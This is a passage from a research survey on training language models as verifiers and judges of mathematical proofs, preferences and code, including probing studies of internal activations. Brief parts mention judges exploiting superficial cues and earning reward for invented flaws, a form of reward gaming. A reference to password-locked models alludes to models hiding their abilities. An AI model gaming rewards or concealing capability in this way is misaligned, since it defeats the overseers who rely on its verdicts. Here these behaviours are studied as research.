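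QwQ-32B-Preview, by contrast, learned from chains it had written itself, so it could not have gained knowledge from a stronger teacher, and the human labels served only to select chains. Its F1 rose by 22.5 points even though its invalid outputs nearly doubled, so training must have changed its verdicts, not just its formatting. However, the reworded prompt raised the untrained model's F1 to 65.4, so about two-thirds of the gain was available without training.

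The 1.5B model's improvement is too large for invalid outputs to explain. Nearly half of its outputs were valid before training, yet it scored far below random guessing, probably because its verdicts were very lopsided. About 94 gradient steps raised its score to 76.3. So little training is unlikely to have taught a small model olympiad mathematics, but a million tokens from a much larger model could well have taught it a routine for checking.

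A second experiment suggests that the content of the chains matters as well as their form. Khalifa and colleagues collected 65,000 chains whose step labels all matched the human ones, and 128,000 chains that only had to reach the right final verdict. Both sets had the same format, but the 1.5B model was a clearly worse verifier when trained on the larger set. The 65,000 chains also produced better verifiers of competition mathematics than the original 1,000 had, so models could still learn more from such data after the short training run. Performance outside mathematics fell somewhat.

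### Preference judges that learn their own reasoning

A preference dataset usually records which of two replies is better but not why, so a judge has no written reasoning to imitate. Researchers can instead let the judge write its own reasoning and use reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant method, but criticizes it for giving every token the same credit and ignoring any written feedback in the data.

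*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) started with 707 difficult and varied preference pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote an explanation for each verdict, and the judge first learned to imitate these explanations. It then went through reinforcement learning on a larger set of preferences, for a total of 9,832 training examples. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only reinforcement learning, on 22,000 synthetic pairs. Of these, 17,000 came from real user requests, and a model produced the worse reply by answering a distorted version of the request. The other 5,000 each paired a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

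| Judge | Starting model | Test | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-J | Llama-3 8B | RewardBench | 68.8 | 84.1 |
| Think-J | Qwen2.5 7B | RewardBench | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| Think-J | Qwen2.5 32B | RewardBench | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| J1 | Llama-3.1 8B | RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 |
| J1 | Llama-3.1 8B | JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| J1 | Llama-3.3 70B | RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| J1 | Llama-3.3 70B | JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 |

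RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tests whether a judge can pick the better of two replies. The J1 scores on it are probably slightly inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep. JudgeBench contains harder pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a judge gets credit for a pair only if it is right whichever reply comes first.

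The first 707 examples produced half of Think-J's gain with Llama-3 8B and a third of it with Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the remaining gain depended on stable output. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for badly formatted responses, the trained 32B model scored 79.4%, lower than before training. Whitehouse and colleagues, however, found that an extra reward for correct formatting made almost no difference to J1.

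Much of the smaller J1 model's improvement on JudgeBench came instead from favouring one position less. Before training, its accuracy was 67.4% with the replies in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training, it was 63.1% and 51.4%. Average accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, but the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by 9.7 points. This change is closer to learning the task's format than to learning mathematics or programming.

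Later work has also rewarded the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplied the reward for the verdict by a second model's reward for the judge's written reasons. Compared with the same training on verdicts alone, this improved two Qwen3 judges by more than 7% on JudgeBench. The second model may have supplied knowledge that the verdict labels did not.

### Does the extra reasoning explain the gains?

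A judge that answers with one word reaches its verdict in a single pass through the network, while a judge that first writes 1,000 tokens gets about a thousand passes and can refer back to what it has written. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) calculates that choosing among *N* solutions with *M* written checks each requires generating *N*(1 + *M*) long pieces of text. For 32 solutions and 32 checks, that is 1,056, whereas a classifier needs only the 32 solutions and one quick pass over each. If the trained verifier does better because of this extra computation, its success is evidence that the one-word judge was limited by too little computation rather than too little training.

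Extra reasoning alone can produce gains of this size. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that deliberation raised small Qwen3 models' accuracy on RewardBench tasks by about 10 percentage points, without any training in judging. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of difficult proofs and solutions, longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6. Averaging several separate checks had little effect on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because each step depends on the ones before it.

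To separate the effect of written reasoning from that of training, an experiment must test both trained and untrained judges, each with and without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested all four combinations on RewardBench. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) did the same for a different task, deciding whether a document supports a claim. They collected explanations from GPT-4o-mini, kept the 24,100 whose verdict matched the label, and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on four-fifths of them, setting the rest aside for development.

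| Study and model | Untrained, direct (%) | Untrained, reasoning (%) | Trained, direct (%) | Trained, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 68.8 | 58.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.4 | 77.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Rao and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B | 55.7 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 78.1 |

For Huang and colleagues, the "trained, direct" column shows the better score of a classifier and a model trained to state its preference outright. The choice matters because the second kind of training evidently failed for Llama-3 8B, which scored 54.6% after it.

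Before training, asking for written reasoning didn't help any of these three models much, and it lowered accuracy by several points in two of them. More computation is evidently of little use to a model that hasn't learned how to use it for judging. On preferences, training without written reasoning produced nearly all of the gain for Llama-3 8B and about three-quarters of it for Qwen2.5 7B, so extra reasoning can't explain that part of the gain.

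Rao and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, since training helped substantially only when combined with reasoning. But the training run for their direct judge may also have failed. The judge scored 57.5%, while AlignScore, an older verifier about a third of its size that writes no reasoning, scored 70.4% on the same test. On scientific claims the direct judge scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The advantage of reasoning over a properly trained direct judge is therefore probably much smaller than 20 points. Reinforcement learning without explanations to imitate scored even lower overall, at 52.6%, because the model drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording.

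Judges trained on much larger datasets seem to depend less on written reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples scored by GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the judges generally agreed more closely with GPT-OSS-120B's scores when they reasoned first. After training, reasoning first made much less difference, at least on test examples from the same source. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, which helped mainly by cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

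Written explanations can even make a verifier worse. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14B model on about 63,000 checked solutions. The copy that only labelled each step as correct or incorrect scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, and the copy that also explained its labels scored 65.7. The first copy still checked the solution step by step, which may be most of the benefit of a written check. Removing the reasoning altogether does more damage. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a small verifier trained without extended reasoning soon wrote little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and its verdicts were much less accurate than those of a verifier that reasoned.

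Another control is a model trained to reason at length but not to judge. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Llama models that J1 started from on 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content, this training raised the 70B model's score from 69.5% to 80.8%, close to J1's 82.7%. On JudgeBench, it lowered the score from 48.6% to 46.0%, while J1 reached 60.0% with reasoning that settled at about 500 tokens. So learning to reason at length accounts for most of J1's gain on RM-Bench but none of its gain on JudgeBench.

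Khalifa and colleagues made the most direct comparison at equal computation. On 200 olympiad-level problems from ProcessBench, they gave ThinkPRM and the untrained model the same token budget and made both continue reasoning by inserting phrases such as "Let me double check". ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher, and the untrained model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Capacity can't explain the difference, since the models were the same size and had the same token budget. Some of the difference may come from tokens the untrained model wasted on loops, but that habit also reflects a lack of practice, since 1,000 examples can largely correct it.

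## Training on verdicts, on solutions and on critiques

ThinkPRM beat its untrained counterpart with the same token budget, but its training also gave it extra practice with mathematical text. A better-controlled test trains one copy of a model to solve a set of problems and another to judge solutions to the same problems, then has both copies judge. If unfamiliarity with judging causes the deficit, only the copy trained to judge should improve much.

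### The same problems, solved or judged

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used three open models, the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and mathematics problems from DAPO-Math-17K, whose answers a program can check. They trained two copies of each model with reinforcement learning, rewarding one when its final answer was right and the other when its verdict on a solution matched the program's.

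The judge practised on solutions it had written itself. At each step, the current model attempted 128 problems eight times each, and the program marked the attempts. The researchers discarded malformed attempts and problems the model had never solved, then chose 128 solutions from a wide range of problems, half right and half wrong. Without this balance, a judge could earn most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict. The balance applies to the batch as a whole, not to each problem, so the judge could still earn some reward by recognising which problems it tends to get wrong.

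The model then judged each chosen solution eight times. Training compares these eight attempts with one another, using (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_j$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A positive value makes that verdict, and the reasoning before it, more likely in future. If two of the eight verdicts are right, those two get about +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that solution.

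Training ran for 1,000 steps, so each judge had extensive practice, giving about a million verdicts on 128,000 solutions. Kapoor and colleagues got most of their improvement from only about 1,000 graded answers, although they reused them many times.

To test the judges, Chen and colleagues used solutions to benchmark problems written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
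|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at judging solutions. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but their results for the largest, at 7B, do not. There, practice at solving added 4.4 points, almost nine-tenths of the 5.0 points that practice at judging added.

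One possible reason is reasoning length. After training, the 7B solver wrote an average of 4,458 tokens per problem, while the 7B judge averaged 1,152 when asked to solve the same problems. If the solver also reasoned longer when judging, the extra computation could have raised its accuracy, as the capacity explanation predicts.

The 1.5B result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because solution training seems to have given that model little new solving skill that could have carried over to judging. Its accuracy when taking the most common answer among 32 attempts rose only from 52.2% to 54.2% on MATH500 and from 22.4% to 23.4% on OlympiadBench, although voting can hide improvement in single attempts.

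The 1.5B model gained 17 points from judging practice, but it started below the 50% that random guessing would score, so about 4 of those points only brought it up to chance. The format explanation fits this part of the gain well, because a model that scores below chance must be giving lopsided or unusable verdicts. Training also narrowed the gap between the smallest and largest models from 19 points to 7.

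Yet none of the judges came close to perfect accuracy. Training closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score at 1.5B parameters, 15% at 3B and 14% at 7B. Training included a million practice verdicts, so unfamiliarity with the task is a poor explanation for the remaining errors. Some of them may have arisen because the judges practised only on their own solutions but were tested on others'.

The before-and-after figures don't show how early the gain came. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues took the judges after 400 steps, when each had practised on 51,200 solutions, and trained them to solve problems for another 600 steps. From smallest to largest, these models solved 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7% of the test problems. Models that had spent all 1,000 steps on solving solved 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%.

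Training only on judging did about as well, at 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%. When GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the opening steps of solutions, the model trained to judge also recovered and reached the right answer more often than the one trained to solve. Learning only how to phrase a verdict would be unlikely to have these effects. Either the training taught some mathematics, or it brought out a habit of checking that helps with both judging and solving.

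### Rewards that mostly change strictness

Proofs are a harder case for verdict rewards because they have no final answer to compare. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The model received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the human one and 0 otherwise.

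On a separate set of competition proofs, training on the labels improved the model's F1 score about as much as a better prompt did without training. With the researchers' usual prompt, training raised the score from 37 to 69. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, and the trained model still accepted 95% of the correct proofs. With a stricter prompt that other researchers had written for olympiad problems, the untrained model also scored 69, and training lowered the score to 65.

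A second test suggests that training made the model stricter but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each of 19 hard problems with numerical answers. After training, the model accepted 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a difference that is within the noise. These figures imply that overall accuracy fell from about 62% to about 53%.

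The test is a little unfair, since a strict judge may have good reason to reject a badly argued solution with the right answer. Even so, Mahdavi and colleagues think training mainly taught the model to notice missing justifications and set a better pass mark. They expect real improvement in judging the mathematics to require harder proofs and longer training.

Their training data also contained easy shortcuts. A small classifier that saw only numerical summaries of each problem and proof reached 75.3% accuracy on the test portion of the same collection. A rule that used only the word "triangle" and a row of three dashes reached 65.1%, higher than GPT-4.1's accuracy. The rule works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more correct proofs than the others in the collection, tend to separate sections with dashes. Rewarding right verdicts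 encourages a model to use such cues as much as to check the proof.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and finding the flaw

A judge can reject a proof correctly for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this can happen in training. Their verifier listed the problems in a proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward was

$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

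where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the score a human expert gave. A verifier that invents a flaw in a proof that really is flawed can still earn the full reward.

To prevent this, they also trained the model to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. The same checking model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so 0.96 may overstate the quality of the analyses. The result still shows that training can improve a judge's reasons without improving its verdicts.

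Three years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had tried to measure this difference in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques of it. In one example, a summary placed a story about "Minecraft Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and a good critique pointed out that the story is set in a video game. Because each model learned all of these tasks together, it should in principle have been able to use any flaw it could detect in one task when doing the others.

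The researchers measured each skill by how much it improved the model's own answers. For each question the model wrote two answers, and they compared three ways of picking one:

- at random, which measures answering
- by the model's yes/no verdict on whether the answer has flaws, which measures discrimination
- by how serious a flaw the model's critique identified, according to a person who checked the critique, which measures critiquing

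If a model picks better answers using its verdicts than using its critiques, it can identify some bad answers without being able to explain what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues found this gap in summarisation, where it stayed about the same size as models grew, and in a logic puzzle that asks for true/false values satisfying a formula. Models picked better answers using critiques than using verdicts in six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

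A model can judge a summary to be poor without identifying a specific flaw, so the gap in summarisation doesn't prove that the model failed to report flaws it had noticed. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a particular worker's writing style and have learned that this worker's summaries are often poor. However, the comparison gave critiques some advantage, because a person discarded the invalid ones.

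Choosing answers by the models' verdicts nearly always beat choosing at random, except on tasks the models could not do at all. Jiang and colleagues later found that models without training in judging rarely chose among their own answers better than at random. The contrast suggests that practice at judging helps, but these models had a lot of it. For each artificial task, such as addition, they trained on 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques, on top of 100,000 solved examples.

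A newer comparison of writing and judging, in *Hard2Verify*, is less informative. Models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. A judge that approved every step would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps, so the result shows only that the models did better than such a judge.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to critique code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

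CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT and many more than human reviewers. Extrapolating from smaller models, McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model with ChatGPT's ordinary training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT. If that is roughly right, much of ChatGPT's shortfall as a critic came from a lack of relevant training rather than from its size. However, collecting CriticGPT's training data took several months, and the planted bugs in the test resembled those in the training set.

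Critics trained only on rankings for unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations than those also trained on code with planted bugs. Without a known bug to look for, the human raters agreed less about which critique was better, and the researchers suspect that this produced a poor reward model.

A critic can also catch more bugs just by listing more problems. McAleese and colleagues found that longer lists included more real bugs, but also more trivial and imaginary ones. Before they added a search procedure that favours longer critiques, CriticGPT reported fewer false problems than the production version of ChatGPT in code with naturally occurring bugs, but its critiques could also be less complete. That version of ChatGPT had far more training. Compared with a version that had a similar amount, CriticGPT reported fewer false problems and its critiques were more complete. It still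 reported imaginary bugs at a much higher rate than human reviewers did.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

Planting bugs and describing them takes skilled workers. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replaced these workers with the model itself. A model that cannot find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it when the prompt also contains a correct one, because it then only has to compare the two. Wu and Raghunathan used the model's judgments with the reference solution as a target, and trained the same model to produce similar judgments without it. The training objective was

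$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^{\star}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^{\star})\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the attempt and $y^{\star}$ is the reference. $V_\theta$ is the judge in training, and $V^{\star}$ is the same model with the reference in its prompt. $D$ measures how much their probabilities differ for everything they might write, including the verdict and the explanation. The last term separately rewards correct verdicts, with weight $\lambda$.

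The method is a form of *on-policy distillation*, in which a model is trained on text it generates itself. The judge writes a check, the informed copy assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in that check, and training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the judge would instead learn to imitate complete checks written by the informed copy. Wu and Raghunathan think this works less well because the judge is never trained to continue from its own phrasing, so training doesn't prepare it for cases where its wording drifts from the copy's.

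They tested the judge in a loop with Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the judge accepted or rejected it with comments, and after each rejection Qwen3-8B tried again, for up to 20 rounds. The test had about 150 "hard" problems, which Qwen3-8B solved in under 20% of its attempts, and about 150 "hardest" ones, which it never solved in 32 attempts.

Wu and Raghunathan report that their method raised final accuracy to as much as twice the level reached with an untrained judge. The doubling must apply to the hardest problems, where the loop's final accuracy was 5.5%, since accuracy on the hard problems rose by about a third, from 20.6% to 27.4%. Without a judge, Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, solved 17.8% of the hard problems and 2.7% of the hardest.

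These percentages measure the accuracy of the solver's final solutions rather than of the judge's verdicts. Each rejection gives the solver another attempt, so a judge could raise final accuracy just by rejecting more solutions. Two further results suggest that the trained judge also judged better. When the researchers set the trained and untrained judges to accept the same share of solutions, the proportion of accepted solutions that were right was three to five times as high for the trained judge. The researchers also replaced both judges' verdicts with the true ones, so that only the comments differed. On the hard problems, the untrained judge's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a message saying only that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained judge's comments added another 3.2.

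The comments are uneven in quality. In one problem, a sequence begins with the numbers 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The solver took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2020 terms. The untrained judge accepted this, while the trained judge rejected it and identified the false assumption. In another problem, about a watch that loses time, the trained judge correctly rejected the answer but criticised the solver for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours, then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

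### A failed recipe and a missing ability

Wu and Raghunathan also tried simpler ways of training the judge on the same problems. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only marginally, and supervised fine-tuning on the informed copy's checks did not help. A version of Shao and colleagues' method, with GPT-5.2 grading the judge's comments, had little effect. The fourth recipe shows that an 8-billion-parameter model is not too small and does not know too little to judge these solutions, as the other three results alone might have suggested.

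Greenblatt and colleagues demonstrated this problem with password-locked models, and here it appears in a realistic setting. The details of the training recipe can matter a great deal. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a way to keep verdict-reward training stable on long proofs by adjusting each token's weight and adding a second model to check that the judge's writing stays fluent.

Verdict rewards improved Chen and colleagues' judges more, but those were older and mostly smaller models with more basic faults to correct. The two studies also measured different things, and a modest rise in verdict accuracy might give a solver little help in identifying what to fix.

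The success of the fourth recipe is harder to interpret than the failure of the others, because the reference solutions brought in outside information. The method needed them, since without them the judge and its informed copy would be the same model with the same prompt, with no difference to learn from. But they weren't sufficient, because supervised fine-tuning used them too and achieved nothing.

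They might also have taught the judge some mathematics, because the informed copy's probabilities reflect a correct solution at every token. The researchers removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, so the judge probably couldn't reuse answers, but it could have learned general methods. However, every judgment it imitated came from a model with the same weights, which could already identify the flaw when it had a correct solution to compare the attempt with.

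A later experiment by Wu and Raghunathan gives a rough estimate of how much the reference solutions helped. They took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and continued its training inside the loop. Final accuracy rose from 30.4% to 39.4% when the solver judged its own work and no reference solutions were used, and reached 43.3% with the trained judge. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the references, though the solver improved at solving and using comments, not at judging as such.

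After the same training, a 4-billion-parameter judge brought the solver to 26.4% on the hard problems, nearly the 27.4% reached with the 8-billion-parameter judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge brought it to 21.7%, slightly more than the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge did. Capacity seems to limit the smallest judge, but it can't explain why the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge did so badly.

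The largest gains were in science. On the hardest questions from SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, Qwen3-8B scored 1.5% alone, 2.1% with an untrained judge and 21.0% with a trained one. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times larger, scored 8.0% alone.

### Checking one proposed error at a time

Finding a flaw involves searching the whole solution, while checking a proposed flaw does not. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated these tasks in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One step splits a proof into parts and lists possible errors in the whole and in each part. The other classifies a single proposed error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof if it confirms at least one serious error.

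The researchers wanted to save experts' time without losing good proofs, so they measured how many invalid proofs a system rejects while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. They used GPT-OSS-120B both to propose errors and to check them, and trained only the checker. The training set had 1,687 proposed errors, of which 784 were serious and 903 were false alarms or minor points.

The labels needed little new human work. Any error proposed in a valid proof counted as a false alarm. For invalid proofs, the untrained checker voted five times with a reference answer in its prompt, and an error counted as serious if at least three votes agreed. Like Wu and Raghunathan, the researchers relied on the model judging better when it can see the answer. They also left out easy examples, meaning those the untrained checker had judged correctly all five times.

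The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs rejected under the 5% limit. In the "whole proof" column, the untrained model judged each complete proof 16 times, and the score was the share of votes to reject.

| Test | Whole proof, untrained (%) | Proposed errors, untrained checker (%) | Proposed errors, trained checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
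| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

Dividing the task helped more than training did on all three tests. With no change to its weights, the model became much better at rejecting invalid proofs once it had specific errors to consider. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level problems, its AUROC was 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of items, and GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were real. Still, they suggest that the untrained model could often confirm a flaw that it would have had trouble finding.

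Training added 19 points on Putnam100 but only 4 on FirstProof-Eval, and it made no real difference on Hard2Verify. Putnam100 uses problems from an American university competition, and 1,044 of the 1,687 training examples came from other problems in the same competition. The larger gain on Putnam100 may reflect familiarity with the competition's style and standards of proof.

The tests are also small. Putnam100 has 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows two wrong rejections, and FirstProof-Eval has 35, which allows one. Nie and colleagues used the test proofs themselves to choose each system's pass mark. When they allowed no wrong rejections, the untrained checker rejected none of the invalid Putnam100 proofs, while the trained one rejected 85.8%. A single valid proof can produce a difference that large if the untrained checker reported a serious error in it with complete certainty.

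This training run is small by only some of the measures that matter for the format explanation. The labels carry at most 1,687 bits, far too little to teach the mathematics of research-level proofs. But the checker produced about 102,000 verdicts in training, over 400 steps of 32 examples with eight attempts at each example. It may have used much of that practice to learn where to draw the line between a minor gap and a serious one, which depends more on standards than on mathematical knowledge.

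On Hard2Verify, the checker had almost no room to improve. The untrained version already rejected nearly every invalid proof for which the first step had proposed a real error, and it rejected few valid proofs. About 15% of the invalid proofs still passed, and catching those would require a better search for errors, which this training did not try to improve.

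## Measurements inside models

Training experiments give only indirect evidence of what a model could already do, through its behavior after practice. Some researchers test more directly whether the numbers a model computes while reading or writing a solution separate right answers from wrong ones. If they do so before any training in judging, the model only has to learn to turn those numbers into a stated verdict, as the format explanation holds. Otherwise, learning to state verdicts won't be enough.

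A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers, called *activations* or a hidden state, and the final list determines the probability of each possible next token. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs transform the information at each token.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

To train a probe, researchers run the unchanged model on examples whose correct verdicts they know, record the activations *h* at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

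$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

matches the known verdicts as closely as possible. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They then test the probe on new examples.

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. With enough parameters and labels, a probe that reads the two numbers in "327 + 471" could learn to do the addition itself. A probe can also rely on clues that have little to do with a verdict. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had a model write conclusions to logic problems and trained probes to predict which were right. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted this better than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The model often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text alone.

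Even when a probe finds a real verdict, that verdict may not affect the model's output. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats probe results as only predictive unless such a test supports them. One such test copies activations from one run of the model into another. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), this can recover the right answer even from a chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong one.

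### Signals of a model's own mistakes

In an early experiment, reported in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, using only problems they had generated and error-free solutions. Their program produced word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the backpacks in a school's film studios. They kept the arithmetic trivial, so the difficulty lay in computing the quantities in a workable order.

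The models mostly went wrong by starting on a quantity before they had computed everything it depended on. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict, just after the model had named a quantity, whether that quantity could be computed yet. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes. The second figure matters more for judging, because the 99% includes many cases the model would never have got wrong.

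Detection required training few weights but took a lot of data. The probe was a linear classifier plus a small adjustment to the model's input layer, and training it took a quarter to a half as many tokens as pretraining. A second version adjusted more weights and reached the same 99% with 0.25% as many tokens. That is still about 100 million tokens, far more than the thousand graded answers that produced most of the gain in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment.

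Correcting mistakes was much harder. When the researchers used the probe to delete suspect steps and let the model try again, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to 80%. A model pretrained on solutions full of mistakes and immediate corrections reached 95%. Ye and colleagues then tried to teach correction to the error-free model with LoRA, using plenty of such data. Average accuracy across the test sets went from 91.8% to between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings. Training all the weights raised the average to 96.9%, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

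Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary open model from Google. The model gets only about 1% of three-digit additions wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit. The researchers collected 800 additions, balanced between right and wrong answers, and recorded the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it writes its answer.

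A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed. One that placed them around a circle worked:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\text{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h)$$

The trained weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the activations a position on a plane, and the angle of that position gives the predicted digit $\hat{y}$. In the last layers, probes recovered the digit the model was about to write roughly 92% of the time, and the correct digit about as often. Most of the classifiers that predicted whether the model would be right were more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%.

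To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, the researchers tested an early layer, where probes could already identify the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe able to add should therefore have predicted the sum from that layer too, but probes predicted it well only from much later layers. The researchers tentatively conclude that the model has already computed partial and noisy information about the result, which the probes refine.

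The error detectors also worked on written solutions. Without further training, they reached about 85% accuracy on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model explained its steps freely, detectors trained on a wider range of sums reached 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Again, few of the errors were corrected after detection. When Sun, Stolfo and Sachan told the model that a flagged step looked wrong and asked it to redo the step, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

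In both experiments, the probes read activations from a model working on its own solution. A judge assesses a solution someone else has already written, and it may not compute the same things while reading as it would while solving.

### A correct sum that comes too late

In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied this difference by having four small models judge solutions to problems such as adding 5 apples and 8 apples. All four could do every sum themselves. When a solution contained the line "5 + 8 = 16" but then gave 13 as the answer, three of them usually noticed the inconsistency. When the solution gave 16 in both places, all four had great difficulty detecting the error. When shown one correct solution and one with such a repeated error, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged both correctly only 12% of the time.

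The models mainly checked whether the two numbers matched. Attention heads in the middle layers made this comparison, while a probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. To test whether this order mattered, the researchers added activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B to layer 1. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

The model had the correct sum, so missing knowledge can't explain this deficit. The format explanation fits better, because the model lacked a way to use that sum in its verdict. But capacity is also limited, because information only moves up through the layers during a single pass, so a result that appears in layer 22 can't inform a comparison in layer 12. If the model wrote the sum down first, the number would enter at the first layer on the next pass. This may partly explain why verifiers benefit from written checks, though single-digit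 sums are much simpler than the solutions those verifiers judge.

### A verdict hidden by a cutoff

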